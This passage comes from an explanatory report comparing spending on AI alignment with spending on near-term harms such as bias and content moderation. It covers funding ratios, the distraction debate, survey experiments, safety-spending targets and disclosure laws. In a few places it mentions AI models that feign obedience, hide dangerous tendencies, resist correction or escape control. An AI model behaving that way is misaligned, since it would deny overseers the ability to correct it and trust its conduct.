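| 2025: five labs' research to all alignment research ($50 billion to $0.65–3.4 billion) | 15–77 to 1 |

A ratio of 10,000 to 1 was about right in 2014. The ratio has fallen since then, but the table cannot show exactly how fast because the safety spending figures use different definitions in different years.

The 1,000-to-1 figure is close to the ratio of corporate AI investment to safety grants in 2025, and most of Globaia's range can also be reproduced by using grants as the safety figure. Such ratios overstate capabilities spending relative to safety spending, because the investment total includes takeovers and companies that do no research on making models more capable, and the grant total leaves out what the labs themselves spend on safety.

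A ratio near 100 to 1 uses a better figure for capabilities spending, but if it counts only grants as safety spending, it too leaves out the labs' own alignment work. Including that work lowers the ratio to between 15 and 77 to 1. Anthropic's figures for one week in July give a ratio of about 16 to 1 for research compute (94 ÷ 6).

Some comparisons err in the other direction by counting only the cost of training one well-known model. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) found that the final training runs of released models took about 10–23% of research compute spending at each of OpenAI and two Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai. The rest went to experiments, synthetic training data and unreleased models.

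OpenAI spent $5 billion on research compute in 2024, including about $500 million on final training runs. The final runs cost 4.5 times as much as that year's $111 million in safety grants, and all the research compute cost 45 times as much.

A ratio from 2025 may also soon be out of date. If grants reach the $1.85 billion in Manifund's rather uncertain forecasts for 2026, and capital spending reaches $730 billion, the ratio of capital spending to grants will fall from 740 to 1 to about 390 to 1.

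## Does money for one kind of work reduce money for the other?

Grants for AI safety grew quickly in 2025 and 2026, and some critics think this growth comes at the expense of people whom AI already harms. Others make the opposite complaint, that companies spend their safety budgets on protecting their brands and neglect alignment. The evidence is thin, but it suggests that both kinds of work lose more funding to products and capabilities research than to each other.

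### The distraction argument

Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist who studies bias in algorithms, applied the argument to money in Wired's *Effective Altruism Is Pushing a Dangerous Brand of ‘AI Safety’* (2022). "Research priorities follow the funding," she wrote, and much of the funding came from billionaires linked to effective altruism, a movement that tries to use evidence and reason to do the most good. One example was an AI safety workshop that offered $100,000 in best-paper prizes. A charity funded by Sam Bankman-Fried, whose cryptocurrency exchange FTX had just collapsed, sponsored the workshop.

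Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres trace these priorities to several overlapping ideologies, including longtermism, the view that an action's value depends mostly on its effects in the far future. In Truthdig's *What’s Behind the Race to Create Artificial General Intelligence?*, a 2023 conversation, Torres cited an estimate that 10<sup>58</sup> people could live in the future. On that estimate, cutting the risk of extinction by one part in a trillion trillion would save 10<sup>34</sup> lives on average. A donor who accepts this arithmetic will put extinction ahead of any harm to the 1.3 billion people now living in poverty. Gebru added that longtermism suits billionaires because it lets them treat racial discrimination in their own factories as a small concern.

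The campaign group AlgorithmWatch makes a similar case about institutions in *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*. Müller and Spielkamp accept that near-term and long-term work could inform each other, but think this becomes impossible when funders treat extinction as a categorically more important problem. They also argue that longtermism suits AI companies because it focuses on risks that do not threaten current profits. As an example of political influence, they cite an Open Philanthropy fellowship that placed Max Katz with Senator Martin Heinrich in 2022. Heinrich later became one of four senators leading the US Senate's work on AI policy.

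Silva and Oduro's main concern is whose suffering counts as a catastrophe. They argue that funders see preventing extinction as protecting everyone but see racism as a problem for one group, even though its effects on Black people have been catastrophic. They quote Max Tegmark, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, who said that other issues "cease to even matter" once humanity is extinct.

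Some of Gebru's complaint is about capabilities spending. Gebru points out that Anthropic raised $704 million in 2021, mostly from donors linked to effective altruism. An investment in a frontier lab mainly pays for building models. If that investment reduced funding for bias research, the money went mainly to capabilities work that investors described as safety.

*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) breaks the distraction argument into steps and questions each one. In one version of the argument, talk of extinction increases hype and investment, which then distract from present harms. The paper offers the simpler explanation that ChatGPT attracted the investment, and that the faster development that followed made people more worried about extinction. It also questions whether more investment in AI would necessarily distract from present harms.

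### The opposite complaint

The opposite complaint is that companies use the word "safety" for whatever protects their reputation. A racist chatbot answer can embarrass a company within hours, while a flaw that might let a future model escape control does it no harm this year. A company might therefore pay for filters and neglect the hardest alignment problems. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* does find that companies' recent communications show strong concern about immediate harms to their brands. OpenAI's failure to give its Superalignment team the promised compute also fits the complaint.

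However, neither fact shows that filters took money from alignment. The Superalignment team's compute may have gone to training new models rather than to filters. Müller and Spielkamp have the opposite worry, that research on existential risk takes up so much alignment funding that companies can neglect immediate problems, such as chatbots that manipulate users' emotions.

Work that protects a brand can also struggle for support. *OpenAI’s ChatGPT push triggers senior staff exits*, an early 2026 *Financial Times* report published in The Irish Times, describes the departure of Andrea Vallone, who led model policy research at OpenAI. Two people familiar with the matter said the company had given her an "impossible" mission of protecting the mental health of users who were becoming attached to ChatGPT.

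### Does fear of extinction crowd out other worries?

The best evidence on public attention comes from three survey experiments with a total of 10,800 people. In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) randomly assigned participants to four groups. Three groups each read five news headlines with short introductions, about either AI's existential risks, its immediate harms such as bias and misinformation, or its benefits. A control group saw no headlines. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that differences in writing would not affect the results.

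The first study had 3,000 American participants, the second had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third had 4,800 Americans. All took place between February and June 2024. Headlines about extinction made people rate AI as more capable of causing such a disaster, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in Study 1 and 0.25 in Study 3. The table shows how the same headlines affected people's views of immediate harms.

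| Question about immediate harms | Earlier study | Study 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Can AI cause them? (1–5) | +0.18 (Study 1) | +0.12 |
| How likely are they within ten years? (1–10) | +0.36 (Study 2) | +0.07 |
| How significant would their impact be? (1–10) | −0.42 (Study 2) | +0.11 |

If distraction were common, most of these numbers would be negative. Only the 0.42-point drop is, and it did not recur in the larger Study 3. Hoes and Gilardi registered 69 hypotheses in advance. Testing that many at the usual 5% level would produce three or four false positives even if the headlines had no effect, so they adjusted for the number of tests. After the adjustment, the drop narrowly missed statistical significance, and only the 0.18-point rise in Study 1 was clearly significant.

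The third study cannot rule out a small distraction effect. Its published p-value implies that the true effect on perceived impact was probably between −0.2 and +0.4 points, so a drop of 0.42 is unlikely but a drop of 0.1 is still possible. Reading five headlines is also a much weaker influence than years of news coverage.

The experiments measured concern, and a participant can rate both dangers nine out of ten, but a foundation with $10 million can't give all of it to both. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) also notes that the experiments leave open what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention. Donors' priorities differ from the public's as well. Participants thought immediate harms were more likely than existential ones, yet the largest specialist funders of AI work concentrate on catastrophic risks.

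Evidence about governments is mixed. *Attention on existential risk from AI*, a forum post from late 2023, covers the period after extinction from AI became a major news topic that spring. President Biden's executive order on AI in October still covered bias, fraud, privacy and job losses. But at the British government's AI Safety Summit in November, three of the four roundtables on risks dealt with subjects related to existential risk. The organisers said existing national and international processes were better suited to dealing with bias and misinformation. The post's author works in AI governance and feels closer to the people worried about extinction.

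Bias was later dropped from the remits of the British and American institutes. Fear of extinction does not explain the American change well, since the new remit did not mention loss of control either.

### Do the same donors choose between the two?

Most of the known money for the two kinds of work comes from different donors. Observer's *How A.I.’s Most Powerful Backers Are Preparing for Its Consequences* (2026) names Moskovitz and Tallinn as funders of research into whether advanced AI could threaten humanity. According to The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Foundations Commit $500 Million to Curb AI Developers’ Influence*, the foundations in Humanity AI include Mellon and Doris Duke, which support the humanities, and Ford and Omidyar Network, which work against inequality.

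AP's *A civil rights lawyer will lead the billionaire eBay founder's philanthropy* (2026) reports that Michele Jawando of Omidyar Network brought in two of these foundations, Doris Duke and the Lumina Foundation, which had been less active in AI. If they had not joined, their money would more likely have gone to the arts or education than to alignment. If a donor who funds alignment for longtermist reasons stopped doing so, they would probably choose another catastrophic risk, such as pandemics, before bias research.

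Bias researchers may face more competition from other public-interest projects. In September 2026, Humanity AI (2026) invited applications for $10 million in grants for community-led projects in education, labour and the arts. A group that wanted to study biased exam software might apply, but it would compete with teachers, unions and artists.

A few funders, such as the Packard Foundation and the US National Science Foundation, pay for both kinds of work. They could move money from one to the other, so their budgets are the best places to look for evidence that funding for one directly displaces funding for the other.

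*Attention on existential risk from AI* lists grants from Ford and MacArthur to three organisations that work on present harms. Averaged over the length of each grant, Ford's support for the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI, rose from $114,000 a year in its 2021 grant to $443,000 a year in its August 2023 grant. Its support for Gebru's institute, DAIR, rose from $333,000 to $550,000 a year. But MacArthur had also given DAIR $1 million over two years in 2021, and the list has no later MacArthur grant to DAIR, so DAIR's total from the two foundations may have fallen. The list is short and ends in 2023, so it can only rule out an immediate collapse in funding.

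Separate donors can still compete for the same researchers. Suppose a bias laboratory has $1 million a year and pays its five researchers $200,000 each. If alignment donors push the going salary up to $250,000, the laboratory can afford only four researchers and does a fifth less work with the same funding. Gebru's point about prizes and student groups is partly about this competition, which grant totals would not show.

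### Where did the closed teams' money go?

Companies have closed or broken up several teams that worked on AI's harms. Twitter cut most of its machine-learning ethics team in November 2022, after Elon Musk bought the company. Microsoft laid off its ethics and society team in March 2023 but kept a separate Office of Responsible AI. *Let's base AI debates on reality, not extreme fears about the future*, published in The Conversation that year, stated that most major technology firms had cut their responsible-AI teams. In November 2023, Meta split up its Responsible AI team and moved most of the members to generative AI products.

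Alignment teams were cut too. OpenAI dissolved its Superalignment team in May 2024 and, that October, its AGI Readiness team, which advised on how prepared the company and the world were for highly capable AI.

If safety work had displaced ethics work inside companies, the staff or budgets of closed ethics teams would have moved to alignment. Meta's staff moved mainly to products instead, and Twitter closed its team while cutting jobs throughout the company. These companies did not publish the teams' budgets, so we can't tell where the money went.

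Content moderation may also be losing money to AI development, although Meta denies that this is why it is replacing moderators with language models. Similarly, The Irish Times reported that ten current and former OpenAI employees said the company had moved resources from experimental work to the language models behind ChatGPT. Mark Chen, the chief research officer, rejected this and said long-term research still received most of OpenAI's compute and investment. Much of the work said to have lost resources was capabilities research, including a project on models that keep learning after training. The report is therefore evidence that a main product can draw resources from other work, but not direct evidence of cuts to safety.

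Staff can also move the other way, as when Anthropic transferred people to safety projects in 2026. In that case, too, the trade-off was mainly with capabilities and products.

### Did safety research take space from ethics?

At the ten conferences in Silva and Oduro's survey, safety and ethics papers together rose from 5.1% of all papers in 2020 to 12.4% in 2025. Both fields' shares grew, while the combined share of other subjects fell. This suggests that new safety papers are not replacing ethics papers one for one.

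Ethics did less well at the seven conferences that do not specialise in it, falling to 4.2% of papers by 2025 while safety reached 6.4%. The number of ethics papers still grew, but more slowly than the total number of papers.

Ethics research might also have grown faster if safety research had stayed small. Tracking individual researchers could test this. If many who published on fairness in 2021 had switched to safety by 2025, especially after receiving safety grants, that would suggest displacement. If most new safety authors came from general machine learning, the two fields would be drawing on different people.

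### Three claims and how to test them

People who argue about competition for funding often confuse three claims: that safety and near-term harm work take money from each other, that both lose money to capabilities research, and that each helps raise money for the other. The table shows how each claim could look in an imaginary lab's budget, in millions of dollars.

| | Capabilities | Safety | Near-term harms | Safety and near-term share |
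|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting year | 900 | 60 | 40 | 10% |
| Safety displaces near-term work | 900 | 80 | 20 | 10% |
| Both lose to capabilities | 1,900 | 60 | 40 | 5% |
| Each helps the other | 850 | 90 | 60 | 15% |
| Displacement and loss to capabilities | 1,900 | 80 | 20 | 5% |

More than one claim can be true at once. In the last row, $20 million moves between safety and near-term work, while capabilities work gets an extra $1 billion, 50 times as much. A comparison of only safety and near-term work would miss that increase.

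The claim that each kind of work helps the other has the least direct evidence. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested messages on 1,063 people. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, they argue that concern about AI rises when the message is about jobs, relationships or mental health rather than extinction. If that concern led to larger public budgets for AI oversight, alignment research could benefit. But concern in a message test is weak evidence that funding would increase.

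Some groups from both sides also campaign together. The Pro-Human AI Coalition, for example, has more than 50 member organisations and wants AI to be "safe, democratized, and fair". Its co-founders include Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, which focuses on catastrophic risks, and Frank McCourt of Project Liberty. Showing that such alliances raise money for both kinds of work would require finding new donors who came for one cause and then also funded the other.

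Sudden changes in funding offer a better test than long-term trends, because many things affect a trend. The collapse of FTX in November 2022 removed a major funder of AI safety. If safety had been displacing bias work, bias groups should have found it easier to raise money or hire people over the next two years than similar groups outside AI did, and harder if the two causes help each other. The US National Science Foundation's grant cancellations in 2025 allow the reverse test of whether money taken from bias projects went to safe machine learning, to other AI research or out of AI altogether.

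ChatGPT was released in the same month that FTX collapsed and changed funding for everything related to AI, which complicates the first test. The cancellations are easier to study because one agency made the decisions and keeps a public record of its awards. For companies, the most useful evidence would be each closed team's budget in its last year and a list of the projects that received its money and staff the year after.

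## Why does the split matter to funders, regulators and companies?

Estimates of the split are rough, but they can affect where donors send money and what regulators demand of labs. Several of these decisions change when someone counts content moderation or bias testing as safety.

### Where an extra dollar does most

Groups linked to effective altruism, such as the charity evaluator GiveWell and the careers adviser 80,000 Hours, have used an informal framework for choosing causes based on how big, solvable and neglected a problem is, as described in Effective Altruism Concepts' *importance neglectedness tractability*. Neglectedness matters because of diminishing returns. As Donny Feng explains on the Effective Altruism Forum, an extra unit of resources does more where people have invested less. Early money can go to the best projects, leaving weaker ones for later funders.

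If every doubling of spending does the same amount of good in any field, going from $1 million to $2 million does as much good as going from $1 billion to $2 billion. The average extra dollar then does 1,000 times as much good in the smaller field.

The table applies this rule to a donor with $10 million. It assumes the world spends $2 billion a year on alignment, $10 billion on moderation and $1 billion on bias work. These are round numbers from the wide ranges estimated above for 2025.

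| Where the donor counts moderation | Current safety spending | Benefit of $10 million more | Current near-term spending | Benefit of $10 million more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near-term harm work | $2 billion | 0.72 | $11 billion | 0.13 |
| Safety | $12 billion | 0.12 | $1 billion | 1.44 |

Safety looks more than five times as good a use of money as near-term harm work in the top row, but near-term harm work looks 12 times as good as safety in the bottom row. The rows differ only in how they classify content moderation, and spending on moderation does not make the next alignment experiment less useful.

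The donor can avoid this mistake by comparing the three fields separately. Another $10 million produces 1.44 units of benefit in bias work, 0.72 in alignment and 0.14 in moderation. Moderation ranks last throughout the estimated ranges, but the order of the other two is uncertain. If alignment receives only $0.65 billion and bias work receives $2 billion, another $10 million produces 2.2 units in alignment and 0.72 in bias work.

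The assumption that doubling spending does the same amount of good in every field matters at least as much as the spending figures. With the table's round numbers, alignment is the better use of money if doubling spending on it does more than twice as much good as doubling spending on bias work. Many donors who worry about extinction would say it does far more than that.

### Small fields can be small for a reason

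More money doesn't necessarily help a neglected field. The field may be small because capable people looked at the problem and found no way to make progress. If alignment were so hard that doubling its funding produced 10 units of benefit instead of 100, the donor's $10 million would produce 0.07 units, half as much as it would in moderation.

Returns can also rise before they fall. A new field may need trained researchers, shared tools and enough computing power before it produces anything useful, so the first few million dollars could achieve less than the next few. A participant in the forum discussion *A cause can be too neglected* thinks the informal framework works best for ruling causes out, while the more formal version from 80,000 Hours is better for comparing scores. Under the informal framework, low spending on alignment is a reason to look at specific projects before deciding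 anything.

It also matters who has neglected the work. If well-informed donors with similar values have already looked at a field and given it little, they may have funded its best projects and rejected the rest. That is a real possibility for AI safety grants, where a few specialist funders provide most of the money. It is less of a worry when companies have neglected the work, since they may have turned down useful research because it would not make a profit.

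### A third of the research budget

Bengio, Hinton and colleagues set the best-known target for safety spending in *Managing AI Risks in an Era of Rapid Progress* (2023). They called on major technology companies and public funders to put at least a third of their AI research and development budgets into "ensuring safety and ethical use". Their list of research problems included overseeing capable systems, interpretability, and models that might learn to feign obedience. A revised version published in *Science* in 2024 added work on bias to the list.

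The target has no separate minimum for alignment, so a company could meet it without doing any. The imaginary $1 billion lab described earlier spends $250 million on human feedback, $60 million on safeguards and $10 million on bias tests. If all of this counts, it totals $320 million, just short of a third. The lab could cancel its $80 million of interpretability and deception research, then spend $14 million of that on better filters for abusive text and the other $66 million on capabilities. This would bring it to 33.4%, and the only remaining work that might count as alignment would be human feedback.

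The counting rule also determines how hard the target is to meet. Before those cuts, the lab spends 40% of its budget on work with some safety or ethical purpose, above the one-third target. Excluding human feedback lowers the figure to 15%, so the lab would have to more than double that spending to comply.

The five leading labs had an estimated research budget of $50 billion in 2025, so a target of one third would have required them to spend about $16.7 billion. They probably spent $0.7–5 billion on alignment and safeguards that year. Meeting the target would have taken between three and 24 times as much, unless they could count spending on human feedback toward it.

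Bengio and colleagues grouped the two kinds of work together because, they wrote, present and emerging risks often share mechanisms and solutions, and choosing between them was unnecessary. This is a good argument for funding both, but it doesn't require a single target. A regulator could set an overall minimum of a third and a smaller minimum for alignment within it. It would then need a definition of alignment that an auditor could apply.

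### Later targets and who would pay for them

AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, a set of tentative proposals for US regulation, includes an option that would require labs to use at least 70% of their compute to serve customers and at least 25% for safety research, leaving at most 5% for capabilities. The safety minimum would start at about 5% and rise if the system worked. Labs could also donate the safety compute to outside safety charities.

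The 25% and one-third targets are shares of different totals, so they can't be compared directly. The 25% is a share of all compute, including what customers use. Safety would get five-sixths, or 83%, of the 30% left after serving customers. The proposal is designed to leave little for capabilities because it is meant to slow AI development.

Auditors would mainly check that the lab had published its code and results, with limited exceptions, and would not have to decide whether each project was about safety. A lab that did capabilities research with this compute would pay the whole cost and share the benefits with its competitors. But the rule would do much less to discourage cheap, publishable work of other kinds. A lab might fill part of its quota with studies of chatbot stereotypes, which could be valuable without being alignment research. Mandatory publication could also make safety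 research less relevant, because a lab would not want to publish tests of its best unreleased methods.

The Institute for Progress, a think tank, suggests that regulators set thresholds for risky kinds of automated AI research. When a lab crossed one, regulators would encourage it to move resources from that work into safety research, society's resilience or the wider use of existing AI. As with the one-third target, a lab could respond without adding any alignment research, in this case by building more products.

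A lab that has to meet a minimum safety share must also take that compute from another use. Gan compares taking it from customers, who immediately lose services, with taking it from capabilities research, which delays better models and the day when customers can use the research chips. In this model, a lab that uses more than 64% of its compute for capabilities research should take some of the extra safety compute from there, because customers lose less for the same reduction in risk. According to one frontier lab's 2026 accounts, at least 73% of its compute spending went to uses other than serving paying customers. Some of that may already be safety research or internal use, so the lab's capabilities research could still be below 64%.

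Timing matters too, because safety knowledge gained early protects against more of the later danger. When Gan's imaginary lab moves compute from customers to safety and uses relatively more of it early on, the probability of catastrophe falls from 75% to 51%, or from 25% to 14% with a lower starting probability. Those starting probabilities are assumptions, so the results illustrate the model and are not a forecast. But they suggest that two labs with the same average safety share could end up with different levels of risk.

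### Does any law require labs to disclose safety spending?

California's SB 53 applies its strictest duties to developers of frontier models with annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish a framework covering ten subjects, including cybersecurity, thresholds for dangerous capabilities, outside assessments and the risks of using models inside the company. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an entry in a database of AI laws, lists all ten, and none of them is safety spending, safety staff or compute for safety research. Developers must also publish a report when they release a new frontier model, but that report doesn't have to include spending either.

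The law's safety duties focus on catastrophic risk, which it defines as a material risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident of a specified kind. Ordinary bias in lending or hiring falls outside this definition. The law also prohibits developers from making materially false or misleading statements about how they manage catastrophic risk, unless the statements were reasonable and made in good faith. This might deter a lab from publishing a false safety budget, but it doesn't require the lab to disclose what it spends on safety.

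New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The governor signed the final amendments on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* reports that the amendments kept most of the act's transparency duties and adopted California's $500 million revenue threshold. Large developers must also file a disclosure statement with the state's Department of Financial Services, which should identify the company, according to Cybersecurity Law Report's *Preparing for Compliance With the NY Raise Act*. A BillTrack50 summary says developers will also help pay for the office that oversees them. None of these duties requires developers to report a safety budget, but officials may be able to ask for more later, since the New York State Senate's text of the act includes a section on rulemaking authority.

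The EU's code of practice is voluntary. According to Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), companies can show in other ways that they comply with the AI Act, and the European Commission's enforcement powers start on 2 August 2026. The code's safety chapter covers only the most advanced general-purpose models. In the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, companies that sign the code recognise that managing severe risks merits "significant investment of time and resources", but the passage gives no amount. They must write a framework that explains which risks they consider acceptable, what protections they would add as risks grow and who is responsible, but it doesn't have to include a budget.

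A regulator who wants to know the split would have to ask for separate spending figures for alignment, safeguards, moderation and bias work. A single figure for "safety" would not show how much went to each, which is also the weakness of the one-third target.

### What companies pay for without a target

Some people argue that public money and regulation should concentrate on alignment because markets already pay for near-term work. Advertisers don't want to appear beside hateful posts, customers avoid abusive chatbots, and the law punishes discrimination. Alignment research benefits everyone, including competitors and people who never use AI, so a company that pays for it gets only a small part of the benefit.

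Suppose a $100 million research project would cut the chance of a $10 trillion catastrophe by 0.01 percentage points. The expected benefit to the world is $1 billion, ten times the cost. But the company can't lose more than it is worth. If it is worth $500 billion, its expected benefit is only $50 million, and a company interested only in profit would reject the project. The same company would spend $100 million on a content filter that prevented the loss of $150 million in advertising revenue.

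Competition makes the problem worse, because a lab that spends more on safety can fall behind one that doesn't. Bengio and colleagues compare companies that cut corners on safety to manufacturers that release waste into rivers. They want developers to be legally liable for harm they could reasonably have foreseen and prevented. In the example, liability would help only for the first $500 billion of damage, because the company couldn't pay for the rest. Lockwood, commenting on an essay by Amodei, also sees limited financial incentive to slow down for safety and thinks a few careful companies are not enough.

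Labs have commercial reasons to do some alignment research. A business that lets an AI agent handle its accounts needs the agent to follow instructions and report its mistakes. Dubach, in *Two Anthropics*, lists customers such as the drug company Pfizer and the insurer AIG, and argues that they chose Anthropic's models after commercial comparisons, not as partners in safety. AIG reported that it could do some insurance work eight to ten times as fast. Contracts like these reward reliability as well as speed, but mainly the kind that a customer can check. A model that hides a dangerous tendency would look as good to the buyer as a safe one.

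Companies sometimes do more than their customers demand. Amodei wrote in an essay that a credible risk was enough for Anthropic to accept "quite significant costs". The company's later decisions to move staff to safety work and delay a training run partly support this claim.

Other voluntary commitments have weakened. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) covers the Future of Life Institute's July 2026 AI Safety Index, in which reviewers graded the companies and gave Anthropic the highest grade, a C+. The reviewers found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped earlier commitments to pause development if their systems became too dangerous. This fits the view that companies struggle to keep expensive promises while their competitors move ahead. However, the institute campaigns for stronger regulation, and its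 judgements are partly subjective.

The other half of the argument, that near-term work pays for itself, is too optimistic about bias work. Advertisers can leave a social network over poor moderation, but people a bank wrongly rejects never become its customers and have little influence over it. Fairer models can also cut a bank's profits, and the legal pressure to test for bias has weakened since the federal rule changed in April 2026. Bias testing may therefore need outside support too, especially where state law is weak.

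Markets pay for a good deal of moderation and for making models reliable in ways that customers notice. They pay much less to protect people who are not customers, or to prevent disasters that would cost more than the company responsible is worth. A funder who wants to fill these gaps would find some in both alignment and bias work.

### The case against dividing the work

Some researchers think the division does harm. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2025), in *AI Safety for Everyone*, argue that treating AI safety as a project to prevent extinction excludes researchers who care about safety for other reasons, misleads the public about what the field does, and turns people who doubt the extinction argument against safety measures. They would prefer to see AI safety as part of the long tradition of making technologies such as aircraft and medicines safe, and they expect this broader view to attract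 more funding.

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh reviewed 383 papers, mostly peer-reviewed, and sorted them into eight kinds of risk. The largest group dealt with noisy or unusual data, such as blurred images that cause a classifier to fail. The smallest dealt with undesirable behaviour, such as systems resisting correction, and included the few papers on existential risk. They also found that some ideas, such as resistance to attacks, apply to both current and future systems.

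The search method explains part of this result. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh looked for papers on AI that contained words beginning with "safe", "robust" or "align". "Robust" is a common word in research on noisy data, so a search for it will find many such papers even if their authors have little connection to AI safety. The search didn't include words for fairness or bias, which makes the review weak evidence about how closely safety and bias research overlap. The search also ended in November 2023 and left out most preprints and forum posts, two limits that they acknowledge.

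They still have a good case that the techniques overlap and that a narrow definition can put people off. But that is a better reason to organise the research together than to combine the budgets. Researchers on bias and deception can share tools, conferences and an office while their lab records spending on each separately. If the lab reported only a combined figure, it could cancel all its deception research and spend the money on filters without anyone outside noticing.

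### Should regulators look at results instead?

Safety spending is useful only if it makes models safer. If competition for researchers doubled their salaries, a lab's safety budget could double without any extra research. A minimum spending share could also penalise a lab that found a cheaper way to make its models safe. By contrast, the EU code treats a method that achieves equal or better safety more efficiently as an advance that other companies should consider.

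Regulators can often measure near-term harms directly. They can estimate how often users see posts that break the rules, or compare how often a lender turns down reliable applicants from different groups. These measures have flaws, but regulators can learn more about the harm from them than from a moderation or compliance budget.

A results-based rule for alignment has to rely on estimates, because nobody can count catastrophes that have not happened. The AI Futures Project's preferred long-term policy is to limit the risk each lab creates, for example to an average of about 1% a month, by combining the judgements of several outside assessors with the same access as the lab's employees. Even at that limit, three labs that each ran an independent 1% risk every month would have a combined 40% chance of causing a catastrophe within 17 months (1 − 0.99<sup>51</sup>).

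Such a limit would reward safety measures that a spending target might miss, like withdrawing a model that misbehaves or choosing a less efficient design that people can understand. But the assessors could be wrong, and labs would press them to give low estimates of the risk. The AI Futures Project also warns that a limit on near-term risk may give labs too little reason to fund alignment research that takes years to pay off. Requiring a minimum share of spending for that research could be useful even with the limit in place.
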